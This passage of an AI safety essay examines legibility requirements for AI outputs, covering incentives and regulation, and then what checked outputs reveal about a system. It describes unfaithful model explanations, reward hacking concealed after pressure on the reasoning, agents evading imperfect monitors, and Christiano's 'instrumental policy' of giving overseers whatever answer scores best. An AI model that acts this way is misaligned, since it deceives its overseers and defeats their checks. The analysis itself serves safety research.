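The most direct remedy is to lower the legibility tax. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if there is no tax, and the aligned system is useless if the tax is at its maximum. In the game, a lower tax reduces what a firm gains by going opaque. If that gain falls from 1 to 0.2, a firm still does better with opaque work, but a premium of just over 0.2 would reverse that. Kim and Lee's translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on school maths, but nobody has shown that this works for long-range advice.

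Buyers could also pay more for legible work. They are most likely to do this when they check the work themselves and would be harmed by errors. A bank that resells risky advice to its clients has less reason to pay, because much of the harm falls on other people. Insurers could offer lower prices to companies whose outputs pass a planted-error test. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for disasters that have never happened.

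Recruits can also put pressure on competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. His account is an insider's impression and doesn't show how expensive a practice can be before competitors won't copy it.

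A common rule would remove the need for buyers to pay a premium, if someone enforces it. If a regulator detects one opaque product in five, the fine must exceed 5 to outweigh the gain of 1. The rule would also need to define checkability precisely, or firms could choose an easy test. A national rule may even hurt the firms that obey it, since a foreign rival can stay opaque and earn 4 while they earn 1.

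Existing laws don't go this far. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice make developers of the most advanced models publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Amodei wants legislation to add independent testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, so it is again adopting only a less demanding form of what it wants for everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. That may make a common rule easier to pass. None of these proposals would by itself require legible outputs.

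The last remedy is to require checkable outputs only where errors could do great harm. If such work accounts for 10% of a developer's computing and the requirement makes it a third more expensive, the total bill rises by only 3.3%, well below the 10% increase that worries Leike. But a hospital that buys AI only for high-stakes decisions would still pay a third more. Developers would also have a reason to label risky work as routine. And many routine outputs, such as small code changes that nobody reads, can add up to a serious risk.

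Alignment research is a good place to start requiring checkable outputs, because mistakes in it could carry over into later systems and the work can tolerate a large loss in performance. But much of this research is the "fuzzy" work that Bowkis and colleagues describe, which people judge badly even when they have time.

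## What a legible output shows about the system that produced it

As a developer who follows the checkable-only rule accumulates outputs that people have checked and accepted, it is natural to trust the system more and perhaps check it less. Whether the outputs justify that trust depends on which of four claims people mean by "legible".

### Four claims in one word

Some people call an output legible when its text is clear, with short sentences, numbered steps and one language throughout. A program can measure these features without an evaluator, as DeepSeek-AI did when it counted words in the target language. But a clear text can leave out what its reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* criticises earlier measures for focusing on conciseness and neglecting thoroughness. It reports that the traces of the most efficient models were among the least useful to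 weaker models.

Legibility can also be a relation between a text and an evaluator, and the checkable-only rule relies on this meaning. The evaluator can be a person or a program, and a program's verdict depends on how the program was written. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject answers equivalent to the right one. For instance, a checker whose reference answer is 0.5 might fail a solution that ends in ½. The paper recommends that anyone who reports an answer as correct also report the checker's version and known failures.

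Formal soundness is a broader claim because it covers every wrong answer that any system of the same kind could submit. An evaluator might judge all of one honest model's solutions correctly and still be unsound, if another model in the same family could write a wrong solution that the evaluator would accept. Zhang and colleagues prove a still broader guarantee. In their procedure, the model answers from a private state that the reviewer never sees, including its weights and any documents it has retrieved. If the assumptions about each check hold, the limit on false acceptance applies whatever that state contains, including an intention to deceive.

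Finally, people may mean that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this "explainability". An explainable system describes its reasoning, whether right or wrong, while a legible solution lets a reader check the answer without considering how the system found it. Kirchner and colleagues consider correctness more important than understanding, especially in high-stakes settings.

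A behavioural criterion concerns only what a system outputs or would output. If one of these claims could be true of one system and false of another that would give the same outputs in every possible situation, the claim isn't about outputs and doesn't qualify.

| Claim | What settles it | Could it differ between the two systems? |
|---|---|---|
| The text is clear | The text | No |
| This evaluator can judge the text | The text and the evaluator's verdicts | No |
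| No system of this kind can get a wrong answer accepted | Everything such systems could write, and the evaluator's verdicts | No |
| The explanation describes the real reasoning | What happened inside the system | Yes |

Only faithfulness fails the test. Soundness passes, although it covers outputs that nobody has written yet and describes the evaluator more than any one system. When a developer shows that an evaluator is sound, all they learn about a particular model is that the evaluator will reject its wrong answers.

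### A correct explanation of a different calculation

Language models produce explanations that are easy to check but don't match how they reached their answers. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. They found that one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

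Anyone who can add can check Claude's explanation and would catch a wrong total. For someone who only wants the sum, it doesn't matter that Claude used a different method from the one it described. The difference matters more in another of Anthropic's examples, in which researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. A careful reader could still find the faulty step, but would be wrong to treat the working as independent confirmation of the hint, because Claude had chosen the steps to fit it.

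Looking inside a model in this way is slow. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. A faster and more common test is to change the input and compare the outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about 3!, which is 3 × 2 × 1. A model works out that the answer is 6. When the user suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and agrees, without mentioning the suggestion. Under this test, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

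Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs. A model could pass them all even if different internal processes produced its answers and its explanations. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of the input changes the answer, the model's real reasoning depends on that part, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. The paper also questions whether tests of a model's inner workings are automatically more reliable.

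The reply is right that outputs can be evidence about reasoning. In the example, they show that the explanation left out something that affected the answer. But passing such tests can't establish that an explanation is faithful to what happens inside the model, because the model might depend on something that nobody thought to change.

Editing the written reasoning is a more direct test. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines models that reason before they act, and requires that the action depend on the reasoning. If researchers edit a driving model's reasoning to call for a right turn, the vehicle should turn right, even if the original camera image implied staying in lane.

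*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace may faithfully reflect what a model relied on and still contain errors, so it recommends testing separately whether the reasoning is valid. Faithfulness and clarity may improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training for correctness alone lowered them by 2.1. These are small changes in scores that already averaged above 90. A language model gave the scores by judging how easy the reasoning was to follow, so they don't show whether people would catch more errors.

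### Two systems with the same solution

Suppose two systems give the same correct, checkable solution to the problem about Shawna's father. One does this to help the user. The other has a different goal, but it predicts that someone will check the answer and that an error would count against it.

The two texts are identical, so they are equally clear and equally easy for any evaluator to judge. If the systems belong to the same family, the evaluator is either sound against both or sound against neither. Faithfulness may not distinguish the systems either, because both explanations are faithful if both systems found the answer by the steps they wrote down. A maths solution describes how a system found an answer, but not why it chose to give a correct one.

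The systems differ in what they would do without a check. A behavioural criterion can cover this difference, since it includes outputs that a system would give in other situations. But to observe the difference, a tester has to create a situation that the second system treats as unchecked.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason to expect systems of this kind. It considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 4. Breaking the rule then increases the reward on average if the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four. Training can therefore favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle, when the agent should treat it as evidence of what people want.

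Baum argues that separate alignment training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell it apart from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during the alignment training. A better monitor helps, but further training can also make the agent better at evading it. This is an analysis of incentives, so it doesn't show how often real training produces such agents. It does suggest that the checkable-only rule removes the reward for obscurity by rejecting every opaque output, but that a system can still gain from a wrong answer that looks right.

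### Giving whatever scores best

Christiano described a precise version of the second system in his 2020 argument about inaccessible information. Suppose the developers of the model that predicts Alice's words now want it to tell them whether she is happy. They can't check its answer, so they reward correct answers to questions they can check, and consistent, plausible answers to the rest.

The policy they intend would put the model's picture of Alice into words. What Christiano calls the instrumental policy would instead respond to each question *x* with

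the answer *y* for which *L*(*x*, *y*) is lowest

Here *L* is the training loss, which is higher the worse an answer does on the developers' checks. Under the instrumental policy, the model in effect answers "Which answer will the people training me like best?" instead of "Is Alice happy?" Where the developers can check the facts, the best-scoring answer is usually the truth, so both policies give it. On questions they can't check, such as whether Alice is happy, the instrumental policy gives whatever answer sounds most believable.

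Christiano worried that training might produce this policy because it scores at least as well as the intended one, provided the model understands its training. It can even score better when the truth looks slightly wrong to people. It may also be simpler to learn. A model that can already predict people's reactions only has to use those predictions to choose its answers, whereas the intended policy requires it to learn how to translate its knowledge into words.

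One reason for hope is that the instrumental policy takes more computing, because the model first works out what is true and then decides what to say. If honest answers scored just as well, the model could save computing by reporting what is true. Christiano didn't see how to use this, since developers who always chose the model that used the least computing might lose to competitors who didn't. He also considered asking two models that can't communicate to agree on a story, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest story to agree on, but he thought that particular scheme unlikely to work.

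The checkable-only rule works quite well against this policy. If the evaluator always scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, a system that follows the instrumental policy will give a correct answer whenever it can find one, because that gets the highest score. The evaluator can't check the claim about Alice's happiness, so the rule discards it, however believable it is. A developer can therefore use the system's checked work without trusting the system, much as mathematicians can accept a proof that Lean has checked without trusting whoever wrote it.

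This protection weakens when the evaluator makes mistakes. If a correct solution would score 0.95 and a wrong one 0.97, the instrumental policy gives the wrong one. An average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of an honest system's errors but 60% of errors in units of measurement. A system that had learned this weakness and made only unit errors would get about 60 of every 100 wrong answers past the reviewers, compared with about 5 for the honest system.

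The check also covers only what the standard includes. A sorting routine might come with a valid proof that it returns the right items in the right order, and also send a copy of the list to another computer. Unless the specification forbids this, the routine passes. The rule also doesn't help if an output takes effect before anyone checks it. If an agent emails a customer or deletes a database, a reviewer who rejects the action afterwards may not be able to undo it.

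A developer should be especially careful about using a record of checked outputs to justify relaxing the rule. A system that follows the instrumental policy could build up a long record without mistakes because people checked every output. If the developer then accepted an output without checking it, the system would no longer have the same reason to be correct.

### Looking for motives in the written reasoning

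A developer might try to tell the two systems apart by reading the reasoning each writes before it answers. A system that is correct only because it expects a check may write that down. This method becomes less reliable if training gives the system a reason to omit such thoughts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, or gaming the reward, became 61% less frequent. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

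In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have taken that drop as a sign that its behaviour was improving. The run was small and not part of any production model, but it supports training only a separate explanation to be legible and leaving the original reasoning alone.

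### The rule as a definition of alignment

Under the output-based definition of alignment, a system is misaligned if it could have produced an output that the evaluator would prefer to the one it gave. Someone could add the checkable-only rule, so that a system is aligned only if the evaluator can check its outputs and they pass. This stricter definition has some odd consequences.

If a definition of alignment requires that people can check a system's outputs, a correct output can count as misaligned. A system might write a sorting routine that works on every list and does exactly what the user wanted. If the reviewer can't follow the code, the system fails the definition because of a limit in the reviewer's ability.

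Whether an output can be checked may also change while the system that wrote it stays the same. A number theorist working alone can't check the first Riemann proof, but one with Lean and a large enough computer can. If the definition of alignment includes checkability, buying the computer would make the system that wrote the proof more aligned. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* recommends attaching a software version to a verdict about an answer, which makes sense, but it is strange to call a system aligned only as of a certain version of somebody else's software.

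A system that never answers has no outputs that could fail, so it passes unless the definition also requires completeness, and some versions of completeness don't exclude it either. Kim and Lee's version requires the evaluator to accept every correct solution the system gives, which is trivially true if the system gives none. The version that Kirchner and colleagues use excludes silent systems because it requires a correct and accepted solution to every problem. But it also excludes an honest model that tries its best and solves 60% of the problems, even though that model lacks ability and isn't misaligned.

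The phrase "could have produced" in the original definition deals with this better. Under that definition, a silent system is misaligned if it could have given a useful, checkable answer, but not if it couldn't. This is hard to apply because someone must find out what the system could have done, and a system can conceal an ability by not using it.

Supporters of the stricter definition can use the same phrase to answer the objection about correct outputs. A system that gives an opaque answer could often have given a checkable one that the evaluator would have preferred. In those cases, the opaque answer is misaligned even under the original definition. This argument fails where no checkable version exists, as with a theorem whose shortest proof is enormous or a policy that rests on thousands of weak patterns.

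They can also argue that alignment should depend on the evaluator, because it is a relation between a system and the people it serves. Advice that suits a central bank with hundreds of economists might leave a small ministry dependent on a system whose recommendations it can't question. A definition based on motives would be hard to apply, since nobody can yet reliably determine a system's motives. And if two systems would give the same outputs in every situation, even when nobody was checking, it is hard to say what harm one would do that the other wouldn't.

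### The rule as a condition for use

The alternative is to treat the requirement as a rule for deployment, which determines what people may use and leaves open whether the system is aligned. A medicines regulator can refuse an untested drug without declaring it harmful, and can approve it later if trial results are good.

This view removes most of the odd consequences. A correct but opaque output is one that people don't yet have enough reason to use. A better checking tool gives them more evidence, so the verdict should change. A system that produces no output passes, but its owner will soon notice that it is useless. Kirchner and colleagues also concede that their formal definition, which is based on checkability, may not capture everything people want from legibility.

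The deployment view's weakness is that it doesn't specify what kind of system developers should try to build. They could satisfy the rule indefinitely with a system they know would deceive them if it had the chance, as long as the evaluator kept catching its errors. That might be acceptable for a theorem prover whose every result goes through Lean, but it would be reckless for an agent with access to a company's email and bank accounts.

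Even so, the deployment view is safer. It takes a pass to mean only that people can use these particular outputs, so the next output still needs a check. A developer who takes a pass to mean that the system is aligned has a reason to stop checking and let it act alone, which is when the instrumental policy becomes dangerous.
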